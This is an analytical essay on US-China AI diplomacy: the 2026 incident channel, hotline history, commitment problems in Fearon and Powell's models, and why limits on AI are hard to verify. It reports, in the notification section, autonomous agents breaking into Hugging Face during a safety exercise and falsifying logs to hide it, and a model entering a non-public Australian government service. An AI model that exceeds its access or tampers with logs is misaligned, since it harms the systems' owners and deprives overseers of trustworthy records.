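During the Cuban missile crisis, official messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to transmit, decode and translate. The two governments signed the hotline agreement on 20 June 1963 and opened the line at the end of August. It was a teleprinter link, and each side wrote in its own language. Written messages gave the recipient time to translate and lowered the risk of a misheard word. Operators exchanged test messages every hour, often passages of literature, to confirm that the line worked and was staffed at both ends.

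The line carried its first crisis messages in June 1967, during the Six-Day War. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*. President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that aircraft from an American carrier were flying to the ship only to investigate. Johnson gave up nothing by saying this, but Soviet vessels were shadowing the American fleet and would soon have seen if it was false. Two days later Kosygin used the same line to threaten military action unless Israel stopped its advance in Syria, and Johnson moved the fleet closer to the Syrian coast. A hotline can carry threats as well as reassurances, so using one is not in itself a cooperative act.

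The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 dealt with more routine dangers. American and Soviet warships had been following, crowding and sometimes hitting each other. In May 1967 Soviet ships collided with the American destroyer *Walker* two days in a row. The agreement required captains to keep clear of each other's formations, forbade them to simulate attacks by aiming weapons at passing ships, and gave them signals for announcing manoeuvres. The navies exchanged information about collisions through their attachés and met every year to review complaints.

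Naval officers ran these annual reviews with little publicity, which helped the agreement survive the worst years of the early 1980s. The agreement didn't end deliberate confrontation. In 1988 Soviet ships bumped two American warships that had entered Black Sea waters claimed by the Soviet Union. But at every review, each navy could see whether the other investigated complaints and corrected its captains. A state that planned to exploit the agreement could easily have signed it in 1972, but to keep up the deception it would have had to behave well for a decade and give up much of what it gained from harassment.

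The agreement also benefited from both crews being present when ships collided. Each navy could compare the other's report with its own logs and photographs, without sending an inspector aboard. AI incidents will often lack this advantage. After an AI agent breaks into a foreign network, the developer and the victim hold different parts of the record, and the two governments may hold none of it.

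### Lines that went unanswered

The United States and China have had a link between their leaders since 1998 and a defence telephone line since 2008. In January 1998 they signed a maritime consultation agreement. It was partly modelled on the US-Soviet agreement but had no comparable rules for encounters between ships and aircraft. On 1 April 2001 an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew made an emergency landing on the island. For hours the American ambassador could not get senior Chinese officials to take his calls, and China held the 24 crew members for 11 days.

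In August 2022 Beijing cancelled several military dialogues, including the maritime consultations, because US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi had visited Taiwan. On 4 February 2023 American forces shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to the Chinese defence minister the same day, but Beijing refused. The two countries' defence chiefs held no substantive talks until April 2024.

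An unanswered call does not prove hostile intent. Chinese officers may have no authority to speak before the leadership has settled on a position. Chinese officials have also long complained that crisis lines make it safer for American forces to operate close to their coast, and Beijing has refused calls as a penalty. For any of these reasons, an AI channel could also go unanswered just after an alarming event, when it would be most valuable. Junior officials would be waiting for instructions, and their superiors might be looking for a way to show displeasure.

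*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* recommends a dedicated line because the existing ones have gaps in speed, expertise, protocols and resilience. A general who answers the defence telephone, for example, may not know what to do with a list of compromised accounts. Hourly test messages on this line would not force a leader to reply, but they would show that trained people were on duty.

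### What the two governments agreed in 2026

Official talks on AI between the United States and China had lapsed for two years. The last dialogue took place in May 2024, under President Biden. In September 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) called the gap remarkable given how fast the technology had moved. Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping then met three times in seven months. Their governments' accounts of these meetings overlap most for September.

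| Summit | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Talks on "AI protocols" to keep powerful models from non-state actors | A dialogue between the two governments, with no published agenda |
| Washington, September | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue", meeting again by November, and a channel for incidents | An "AI Dialogue", meeting again in November, and a channel for incidents |
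| Shenzhen, November | A spoken pledge on human involvement in military decisions | Closer communication on AI safety, and AI always under human control |

Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that, after the May summit, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed only that the leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue. Bessent hoped to begin within four to eight weeks, but the first session took place about four months after the summit, during trade talks held between 20 and 23 September. According to China's commerce ministry, cited in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng set up the dialogue within the two countries' economic and trade consultations.

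Bessent and He deal with each other regularly and can speak for their leaders, but neither runs a cybersecurity agency or an army. Relying on them also exposes the AI talks to any breakdown over trade, and the current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the September texts one after the other. They match almost word for word, and the visible difference is what they call the technology. Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", and the White House announced that both sides would use the new term, but China's text kept "AI". Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reported that China's foreign ministry said it "respects the US side's wording" but did not adopt it. The disagreement is trivial, but it shows that a White House statement about what both sides accepted does not always establish what Beijing accepted.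 The channel appears in both texts, which makes it the firmest result of the year.

China's foreign ministry also said in September that the two militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). If they do, an AI incident might be raised on either of two lines, and somebody will have to decide which to use.

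Neither text defines "incident". Berkowitz (2026) noted at the time, in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, that it was unclear which events would qualify or what notice each side would give. Two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that the public documents still did not identify who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring big AI companies to report serious incidents, so that they would have the information to share.

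The leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November did not publicly fill these gaps. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. The Chinese account of the meeting, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi called for more coordination on AI safety risks, but it mentions neither model testing nor the incident channel. The two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship, which could later include the channel.

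Shenzhen's addition came from Bessent, who told the broadcaster CNBC the next day that both leaders wanted humans involved in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement contained this agreement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither side had explained how it would work. Its scope is also uncertain, because in the remarks carried by The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent spoke first of "any military decisions" and then of "major" military operations. Letting a drone choose its own target in a skirmish would violate the first version but perhaps not the second. Xi's published remarks about human control are compatible with either.

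The next session of the dialogue was due soon afterwards, on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* from the Taiwanese news group UDN. It is not publicly clear whether the session took place. Trump and Xi may return to the subject at the Group of 20 (G20) summit in Miami in December.

### Cooperation alongside chip controls

On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. Chinese developers had been renting computing power from data centres in South-East Asia because they could not buy the best American chips directly. Beijing called the restrictions "economic coercion", according to WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*.

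The rule restricting chips is poor evidence that Washington would abuse an incident channel. The US government might restrict chips whether it merely feared China or hoped to dominate it, and in either case it would want to hear about a runaway Chinese model. The rule is better evidence of whether the United States would ever accept a slowdown that left China level with it.

Distrust could still make the channel less useful. A Chinese official who reports that a domestic model has escaped its developer's control must consider what Washington will do with the information. On 20 November Bessent called Chinese models dangerous and claimed that AI-based attacks came from them (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). The claim was hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own incidents earlier in the year, and it gave Beijing reason to expect that Washington would use any admission to justify further controls. Cai Cuihong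 of Fudan University had said in May that exchanges of incident reports must be reciprocal, and that China would not be "folded passively" into arrangements that the United States had defined alone. If only one government's admissions lead to sanctions, that government will soon stop sending warnings.

Beijing did not break off the AI talks over the rule, as it had broken off military talks in 2022. It threatened countermeasures but gave Trump an unusually warm welcome. Keeping the talks going could mean that Beijing values the dialogue, or only that it wants relief from chip controls. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero, quoted in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, thought Chinese officials blamed divisions within the administration for the curbs and saw Trump as their best hope of stopping more.

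Relations worsened within two weeks of the summit. Washington announced plans for new 20 per cent tariffs and warned American firms about the risks of operating in China, while Beijing imposed export controls on some advanced robots, according to The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms*. Kim's finding that people take hostile acts more seriously than conciliatory ones suggests that officials on both sides will remember these measures better than the channel. Chris McGuire, a former official on the US National Security Council, told a panel that September's modest results might be close to the most the relationship could support.

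### A notification, worked through

Nearly 700 autonomous agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters account that VOA cites. The channel would have to handle a break-in like this at a similar platform in China.

The platform's engineers would probably see strange activity first, coming from rented servers that could belong to anyone. OpenAI would have the best evidence of what had happened in its records of the agents' actions, but somebody there would have to look at them first. The US government would know nothing. Because the agents had falsified logs, both companies might initially misunderstand what had happened.

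China's rules require network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities within four hours, or within one hour for critical infrastructure. American duties are looser. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to a state emergency office, or 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. The law mainly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so a break-in that hurt nobody might not count. Chinese officials could therefore be asking about the attack within a day, before the Treasury, which represents the United States in the dialogue, had heard anything from OpenAI. To handle such a case, the channel would have to carry questions as well as warnings, and Washington would need the power to get quick answers from a private company.

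Officials would then have to decide whether the event qualified. Triolo thinks an agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country is a likely trigger, which would cover this case. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. By that standard, a break-in at a model-sharing platform might never reach the channel. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* proposes a checklist that would immediately escalate a few kinds of event, including the theft of a model's weights and a developer's loss of control, before anyone has confirmed harm. The checklist suits this case well because 700 agents can do a lot while officials argue about severity. But it excludes military uses of AI, where a misreading could be most dangerous.

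A useful message could be short. It would identify the servers and accounts the agents had used, give the times of the intrusion, confirm that OpenAI had stopped the run, and name an engineer the Chinese platform could call. It would not need to describe the model or the exercise. The hardest detail to disclose would be the flaw that let the agents in. The platform needs this information to repair its systems, but other companies may have the same flaw, and American intelligence agencies may want to exploit it.

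The Chinese engineers could compare the times and addresses with their own records, if they had copies the agents could not alter. They could also see whether the activity stopped when OpenAI said it had. They could not tell from either check whether a person had directed the agents. Christopher LaRoche raised this problem in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in November. In a passage quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, he wrote that it was unclear how either government would assure the other that "a deliberate attack was not underway".

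Saying "it was an accident" is weak evidence, since a deliberate attacker would say it too. A detailed early warning is stronger evidence because it lets the victim lock the intruders out, which would end an attacker's operation but do an honest sender little harm. Suppose Chinese investigators initially consider an accident and an attack equally likely. If 60 per cent of accidents but only 5 per cent of attacks would produce such a warning before the victim had noticed anything, receiving one raises the probability of an accident to 92 per cent. If the explanation arrives after Beijing has complained, when 90 per cent of accidents and 60 per cent of attacks would produce one, the probability rises only to 60 per cent. The investigators should be warier if the intruders had already taken what they came for, because an attacker that has finished loses nothing by claiming it was an accident.

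The incident did not involve China. Neither did another disclosed later, so the US-China channel would not have helped Australia, the country affected. OpenAI said that during a training and evaluation exercise in June, one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service, but it found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records.

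### The cryptography disclosure

On 5 December, two competitors, Anthropic and OpenAI, announced in a joint statement that each, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies also brought forward their own adoption of those standards to the first half of 2027.

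Withholding the methods is responsible, but it reveals little about the companies' intentions, because someone who wanted to read other people's messages would also keep the methods secret. The announcement reveals more, because a company that planned to exploit the discovery would have said nothing. A secret weakness is most valuable while its targets are unaware of it, and the companies have now given every government and bank a reason to replace vulnerable systems.

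When the two companies announced together, they also gave up the chance to claim sole credit. This sacrifice was probably small, because each knew that others could make the same discovery, and a company that kept quiet would have looked reckless if the weaknesses had later become public. The statement therefore shows that two rivals can coordinate when discretion suits them both, but it is weaker evidence that they would do so if one stood to lose its lead.

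The companies told the US government first, which is the obvious choice for most Americans. But the National Security Agency (NSA) both protects American networks and breaks foreign codes. On 2 December, before the public knew why, it urged the operators of the most sensitive US networks to move faster to the new standards. The official in Beijing could reasonably conclude that American intelligence had time to use the weaknesses, or at least to prepare for them, while Chinese networks remained exposed. There is no public sign that Washington used the new incident channel to warn China.

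The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency, after a briefing from the Americans, judged the discovery new and valid, agreed that it concerned algorithms now in use, and saw no immediate threat. This assessment should satisfy most of Britain's allies, but China would want evidence that did not come from a close intelligence partner of the United States. If the weaknesses are already practical to exploit, the companies could provide that evidence by solving a test problem chosen by Chinese cryptographers. This would prove the result without revealing the method, but it would also confirm to every hostile government which algorithm to study.

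It is less clear how far the companies will restrain themselves from here. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked them to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. Their statement announced restricted access to the findings and new safeguards against models that might help develop attacks, but no pause. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume such discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. Her point is supported by the two companies having made the discovery separately. If Chinese developers are only months behind, the Americans' secret may not last long, and Washington would gain less than it might suppose by keeping it from Beijing.

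### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

A wider agreement could include countries like Australia that the bilateral channel leaves out. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on governments to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain plans to use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

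The United States and China both belong to the G20, so the Compact would not first have to bring them together. Disclosing a failure to twenty governments is a harder test of the will to cooperate than disclosing it to one, because more rivals learn of it and the sender has less control over who passes the details on. For the same reasons, governments may agree to disclose only what is already public. A two-stage rule might suit them better, in which the sender quickly gives the technical details to the affected country and later gives a shorter account to everyone else.

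Britain gives up very little by proposing the Compact. It would send a stronger signal by first requiring AI companies in Britain to report incidents to its own authorities. It would lose some goodwill among developers, and it would have reports to share. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill, although a parliamentary committee called for such a bill in September. The US government may be harder to persuade than the developers. Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, and Burnham's plan needs American support to cover the companies whose models caused the known incidents of 2026.

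## Can a state credibly promise restraint with AI?

An agreement like Burnham's would ask governments to promise how they will behave once AI is far more powerful than it is today. This raises the commitment problem, which is especially serious when power is shifting. In Fearon's model of such a shift, one state expects to grow much stronger than another. The rising state would gladly promise not to use its new strength to demand more, because the promise would keep the peace while it is still weak. But both states know it could break the promise later, so the other state may prefer to fight early, while it still has a good chance of winning. It may do so even if it never expects to be attacked, because it fears the peace terms it would later have to accept.

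Fearon thinks this commitment problem played some part in 1914. German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have liked to promise not to push so hard in the Balkans that it endangered Austria-Hungary, but a stronger Russia would have been tempted to push anyway, and Austria-Hungary would have had to give way. Fearon thinks this fear made Berlin more willing to risk war, but did not cause the war by itself.

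### When no present gesture is enough

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the United States and China are dividing benefits worth 10 now and 90 later, after AI has matured. A war would destroy a fifth of whatever was left to divide, and the winner would take the rest. Each side has an even chance of winning today, but the United States will have a 90% chance later.

A war now would give each side an expected 0.5 × 0.8 × 100, or 40. Sharing everything equally would give each 50, so both prefer to share. But in the later period the United States could expect 0.9 × 0.8 × 90, or 64.8, from a war, and would no longer accept an equal share of 45. To avoid that war, China would have to give it 64.8 and keep only 25.2.

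The most the United States can do now is give China all of the first 10. China would then get 35.2 in total, still less than the 40 it expects from fighting now, so even this concession fails. It might prove that American leaders are sincere, but China is worried about what any American government would do later.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a general condition. If states care about the future almost as much as the present, bargaining breaks down when

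Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*,

where Δ is the rise in one side's chance of winning and *d* is the share of the benefits that war destroys. When *d* is 0.2, a rise of more than 0.25 is enough, and in the example the rise is 0.4. Speed matters as much as size. If the same rise came in several small steps, China would never gain enough by fighting now instead of a little later to justify the cost.

The condition also shows why nuclear weapons make an all-out preventive war unlikely. If war would destroy half of what is at stake, Δ would have to exceed 1, which is impossible. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* nevertheless applies Fearon's argument to AI and finds a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence. This argument could be more plausible if AI weakens nuclear deterrence itself, for instance by locating an enemy's submarines and missile launchers, or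 if a rival chooses an action much less destructive than war.

Under "mutually assured AI malfunction", a proposal that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum examine, states would deter each other from building superintelligence by threatening to disrupt any such project, first with covert sabotage or cyberattacks and as a last resort with missiles. They think this might delay superintelligence, but if developers secured their data centres well enough to prevent sabotage, only missiles would be left. A state might also attack because it wrongly believed that a data centre was training a dangerous system.

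In the example, a penalty for breaking the promise could keep the peace even if it were too small to secure an equal split. If China received all of the first 10, it would need only 30 later to make peace as good as war. The United States would then get 60 instead of the 64.8 it could get by breaking its promise, so any penalty above 4.8 would be enough. Securing an equal split would take a penalty of 19.8.

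Fearon also suggests that a rising state could give away some of its new strength. European powers once did this through "compensation", in which a power that acquired territory let its rivals make matching gains. The closest equivalent in AI would be to share models or chips, the opposite of what American export controls do. If sharing kept the later American chance of winning down to 0.8, China could get up to 42.4 from peace and would have no reason to fight.

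### What American restraint might involve

Patell and Guest look for ways to make a promise of restraint believable. By restraint they mean that the United States would decide not to threaten its adversaries' survival, even if it had AI that made this easy. Restraint differs from pacing because the United States could still develop AI as fast as it liked. The decision would be the government's, although companies build the models. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers saw AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing system, as an extension of American state power, so a company's success may alarm Beijing whatever Washington intends.

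In the formal model, an aggressive government keeps its promise only if the penalty for breaking it is at least as large as the gain from domination. When the penalty is that large, aggressive and restrained governments behave alike. Their behavior therefore doesn't show China which type it faces, but China no longer needs to know this to be safe.

It is hard for a state to make a promise of restraint credible by agreeing to penalties for breaking it. The gains from domination could be enormous, and penalties set today might seem trivial to a country that AI had made much richer. By then, other governments may also have lost the means to punish a breach.

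Governments also change, so China might trust the current US administration completely and still doubt the one that takes office in January 2029. In the model, China refrains from preventive war only if the chance that a restrained government turns aggressive is no greater than the loss from that war divided by the loss from being dominated. If those losses are 10 and 50, China can tolerate a chance of up to 20 per cent.

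Patell and Guest discuss many possible measures, of which these are the main ones.

| Measure | What the United States would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Diplomacy | Repeat and explain its assurances in regular talks | Words alone are cheap |
| Model rules | Write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how AI models should behave | Developers cannot make models obey reliably |
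| Appointments | Give key posts to officials with a record of restraint | Power may change them, and successors may differ |
| Oversight of secret weapons | Tell more of Congress about weapons derived from AI | This may reveal that such weapons are coming |
| War powers | Consult Congress before a first strike | Similar bills have failed |
| Escrow | Keep AI chips in a country that could seize them | The United States might take them back by force |
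| Defensive weapons | Build weapons that work only after an enemy attacks | Either side might fool the sensors |
| Automatic penalties | Let a first strike trigger the loss of key American assets | A false alarm could be disastrous |

How well a law restrains a state's use of AI depends on its details. A 2014 bill would have required the president to consult Congress about significant armed conflicts, which it defined as combat operations involving members of the armed forces for more than a week. An AI-enabled first strike might fall outside that definition, because it could involve no soldiers and be over in hours. Rules on covert action also have gaps, because in some circumstances a president can keep most of Congress uninformed indefinitely.

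If the United States were due to get its escrow deposit back on a fixed date, an aggressive government could wait until then to break its promise. Patell and Guest propose housing the chips abroad permanently and letting American users reach them remotely, so that the deposit stays useful while it is at risk. To break its promise without losing the chips, the United States would have to attack its rival and recover them at the same time. For the deposit to remain a deterrent, the value of the chips would still have to keep pace with the value of dominating the world.

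Patell and Guest also consider guarantees that would make domination impossible, for instance by building AI that cannot or will not help with it. An adversary would have to verify that the known systems had these limits and that no hidden systems existed. A model that refused to design weapons might still make scientific discoveries with military uses, or help build a successor without these limits. Hardware that restricts what chips can do might help, but it is not yet mature.

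### Why uncertainty makes restraint easier

These obstacles are greatest when China is certain that the United States will gain overwhelming superiority and wants to use it. But China may doubt that such superiority is possible, that the United States is close to it, and that any American government would use it to threaten China's survival. Suppose China puts the probabilities of these three conditions at 60, 70 and 60 per cent, each assuming that the earlier conditions hold. The danger is then about 25 per cent, slightly above the 20 per cent it can tolerate. Measures that reduced the last probability from 60 to 45 per cent would lower the danger to 19 per cent. If China were certain of the first two conditions, the same measures would leave the danger at 45 per cent.

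China may also expect to catch up eventually, in which case the promise has to last only until then. This is the most persuasive part of Patell and Guest's argument, because modest measures might be enough. But they are more likely to be enough while Chinese officials doubt that AI can bring a sudden strategic advantage, and that doubt may not last. The cryptography disclosure in December 2026 probably weakened it. Modest measures therefore have the best chance early, before either side feels much need for them.

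Patell and Guest expect each of their near-term measures to be inadequate alone and say only that several together may suffice. They think the United States is very unlikely to accept their more drastic proposals now, and they do not argue that it should. They also warn that if the country could make binding promises, others might demand unreasonable ones.

### What military pledges are worth

Governments have already made some promises about military AI. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (White House, *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping*, 2024). Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser, told reporters that the two countries had never said this together before (White House, *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). The United States, Britain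 and France made a similar commitment in 2022.

Neither leader would normally gain much by breaking this pledge to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. If software could order a nuclear attack, a malfunction could launch one, and the leader would no longer control the decision. The pledge is therefore believable, but it is weak evidence of peaceful intentions, since an aggressive leader would keep it too. A government would be more tempted to break it if it feared that a surprise attack could kill its leaders before they could respond. The Soviet Union built a partly automated system called Perimeter to guarantee retaliation in that case, and its existence became public abroad only in the 1990s. AI that made surprise attacks more effective would give governments the same motive, and a rival would probably not notice the breach. The pledge also allows both countries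 to use AI to detect attacks and advise leaders, where a mistake could be just as dangerous.

The US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy covers much more. Governments that endorse it agree, among other things, to review the legality of military AI, test it, put senior officials in charge of high-consequence uses, and keep the ability to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. More than 50 states had endorsed it by late 2024, but China was not among them. An early draft included a commitment to human control over nuclear weapons, but the final version left it out.

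The declaration isn't legally binding. A state that ignored it would risk embarrassment and perhaps some difficulty working with allies, if anyone found out. Testing and legal reviews take place inside defence ministries, and the declaration has no inspectors. Allied officers who use the same equipment might notice poor practice, but Chinese officials would have little evidence to judge by. Careful armies also have their own reasons to test weapons, so the declaration is more useful for spreading good practice among allies than for reassuring a rival.

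National rules can be more specific. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, last revised in 2023, requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve every strike, and the deputy secretary of defence can waive a senior review when the military need is urgent. Officials who broke the directive could face discipline, and Congress or journalists might expose them. But the Pentagon could easily change its policy, because it can rewrite the directive without asking Congress.

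Laws would be harder to reverse. Frudd reports that in June 2026 Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills to preserve human accountability and judgment in military uses of AI, but neither has passed. In September, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. The command could operate within the existing rules, but a Chinese planner could see it much more easily than any safeguard.

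China's position gives Americans similar difficulties. In 2018 it said at United Nations talks that it would support a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on their development. It defined these weapons so narrowly that hardly any military would want one. For example, they had to be impossible to switch off once activated. China would therefore give up little by keeping such a promise.

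The November 2026 understanding between Trump and Xi on human involvement has the same weaknesses as these pledges, and a commander could also undermine it without openly breaking it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that, without clear limits, officers under wartime pressure could come to rely on what machines recommend. A person who approves every recommendation within seconds is still "involved". To detect this, outsiders would have to know how often officers rejected the machine's advice, and armies are unlikely to share that.

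### Does a lead make cooperation easier?

Bessent attributes China's willingness to talk to the American lead in AI. During the May summit he said that the two sides could have "wholesome discussions" on AI "because we are in the lead", as Avcioglu reported in *US can hold AI talks with China* (2026). He doubted that they would be having them if China were far ahead. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper released the same day, makes the fullest case for this view. It argues that a close race would press companies to skip precautions and make governments reluctant to regulate. It also argues that tighter export controls and action against the copying of American models might give the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months and more influence over safety in China.

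A country with a two-year lead can pause for six months and stay ahead, while a country with a one-month lead cannot. This fits Roussel and colleagues' model, in which racing is most likely when rivals are nearly level. A country that is behind also has more reason to ask for limits.

But the lead that lets the United States exercise restraint also makes its promises harder for China to believe. In Powell's terms, a widening lead increases Δ. Anthropic calls 2026 a likely "breakaway opportunity for American AI", and a Chinese planner could read that as a warning of the rapid shift that makes early action attractive. The American terms add to this difficulty. According to AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models*, Bessent wanted to build "US values" into AI practices and "roll those out to the world". Anthropic also has a commercial interest in controls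 that hold back its Chinese competitors, though this does not make its argument wrong.

The record only partly supports Bessent. The United States was also ahead between May 2024 and September 2026, when official talks on AI had lapsed, so a lead does not guarantee talks. The lead has not made Washington much keener on limits either. In September 2026 Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The evidence from the Cold War is mixed. The 1963 test ban came when the United States was well ahead in nuclear weapons. But Moscow rejected an American proposal in 1964 to freeze the number of missiles and bombers, which would have left it permanently behind, and accepted limits on missiles only in 1972, after it had caught up. China may likewise talk about accidents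 while it is behind but refuse any cap that would keep it behind.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that winning a race would not make anyone safe. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next one arrives. Learning to make AI follow its developers' intentions would not by itself prevent misuse, a preventive war or a gradual transfer of power from people to machines. Racing also encourages the rival to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that a state might have reason to race if it were certain that its rival would, but they think no state is in that position, because each state's conduct affects what its rival does.

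Those who fear exploitation can answer with Fearon's account of Finland in 1939. Stalin demanded some tiny islands that he seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the Soviet Union invaded. A country that gives up time or chips likewise weakens its position in the next negotiation. Learning about a rival's intentions brings peace only if those intentions are tolerable. In Powell's example from the same year, British leaders became less willing to accommodate Hitler as they became more certain of what he wanted.

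This objection is strongest against a slowdown that only one side observes. It is weaker against restraint as Patell and Guest define it, because the United States would keep its lead and give up only the option of threatening China's survival. Powell's analysis also suggests that concessions are less dangerous when each one changes the balance only slightly. For example, a state that gave up one month of progress at a time could stop if its rival exploited the first.

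Much of this dispute depends on how large a lead a country needs for military dominance. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suspect that one generation would not be enough and that a country might need to be many generations ahead. If so, with a lead of 6 to 12 months, the United States has little to gain from racing and China has little reason to attack. If AI speeds up its own development so that a small lead can become decisive within months, the dangers of a race and of an attack are both much greater.

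The parties also disagree about whether a lead can last. Anthropic believes export controls can preserve it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that AI companies can yet stop a determined state from stealing their models. According to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*, Bessent told Congress that Chinese developers "distill" American models, meaning they train their own models on the outputs, and called the term a polite word for stealing. If copying is that easy, a lead may bring all the risks of a race and disappear before it can be used to secure an agreement.

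Finally, they differ over whether China would race regardless of what the United States did. In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum saw no race to human-level AI, partly because governments were investing little in the most advanced systems and many developers published their models' weights. The second reason is weaker now, because Anthropic reports that Chinese laboratories seem to have started keeping their best models to themselves. That could mean Beijing has joined a race, or only that the companies want to make money. To tell which, American officials would need to know what those laboratories are training and how much compute they are using.

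## Why are limits on AI hard to check?

Suppose the United States and China agreed that for one year no developer in either country would train a model more capable than its existing ones, and that each country would admit the other's inspectors to its data centres. The inspectors could count the chips and estimate from power meters how heavily they were being used, but would have much more trouble finding out what the chips were being used for.

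### What an inspector would see and miss

The chips that train a forbidden model can also be used to answer customers' questions, run safety tests or forecast the weather. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) observes that almost all technology has both civilian and military applications. States do not want to limit the valuable civilian ones. An inspector who could watch the traffic between chips might recognise a large pretraining run, in which thousands of chips constantly exchange results. Reinforcement learning is easier to disguise, because much of it consists of a model producing answers, as it also does for customers.

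Even an inspector who could read a description of every job would have to decide which jobs a limit covers. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) looked for a definition that companies could not escape by relabelling their work and that reasonable experts would apply in the same way. Progress would also have to slow if governments limited the compute spent on the activities it covers. The simplest definition that meets these conditions covers everything an AI company does, but it would leave no compute free for safety research. Westover and Sheffield's own definition exempts some work and deliberately errs towards restricting harmless work.

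Limits on AI are also hard to check because models can be copied. Inspectors who watched the Soviet Union destroy a missile in 1988 knew that one fewer existed, but an inspector who watches a developer delete a model learns nothing about other copies. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Rivals can also copy a model's abilities without its file. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* lists several ways Chinese developers follow American ones, including training on American models' outputs, reading about promising techniques and stealing secrets. It estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind without these methods. An inspector in a Chinese laboratory might therefore see a modest training run and miss how much of the resulting model's ability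 came from elsewhere.

Research inside a company leaves even less for outsiders to see. A better training method may amount to a few lines of code, and developers use their newest models internally before releasing them, if they release them at all. METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, but the finding relied on such unreleased models. A foreign government can usually see only the public models, and thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at those could have argued that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump with Mythos.

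Finally, inspectors can visit only the sites they know about. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) describes how Iraq concealed much of its nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War and most of its biological programme for years afterwards. Outsiders discovered what Iraq had hidden only when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. American intelligence agencies came to expect concealment, so finding nothing no longer reassured them. In 2002 they concluded, almost entirely by presumption, that Iraq was still pursuing weapons programmes it had suspended by 1996.

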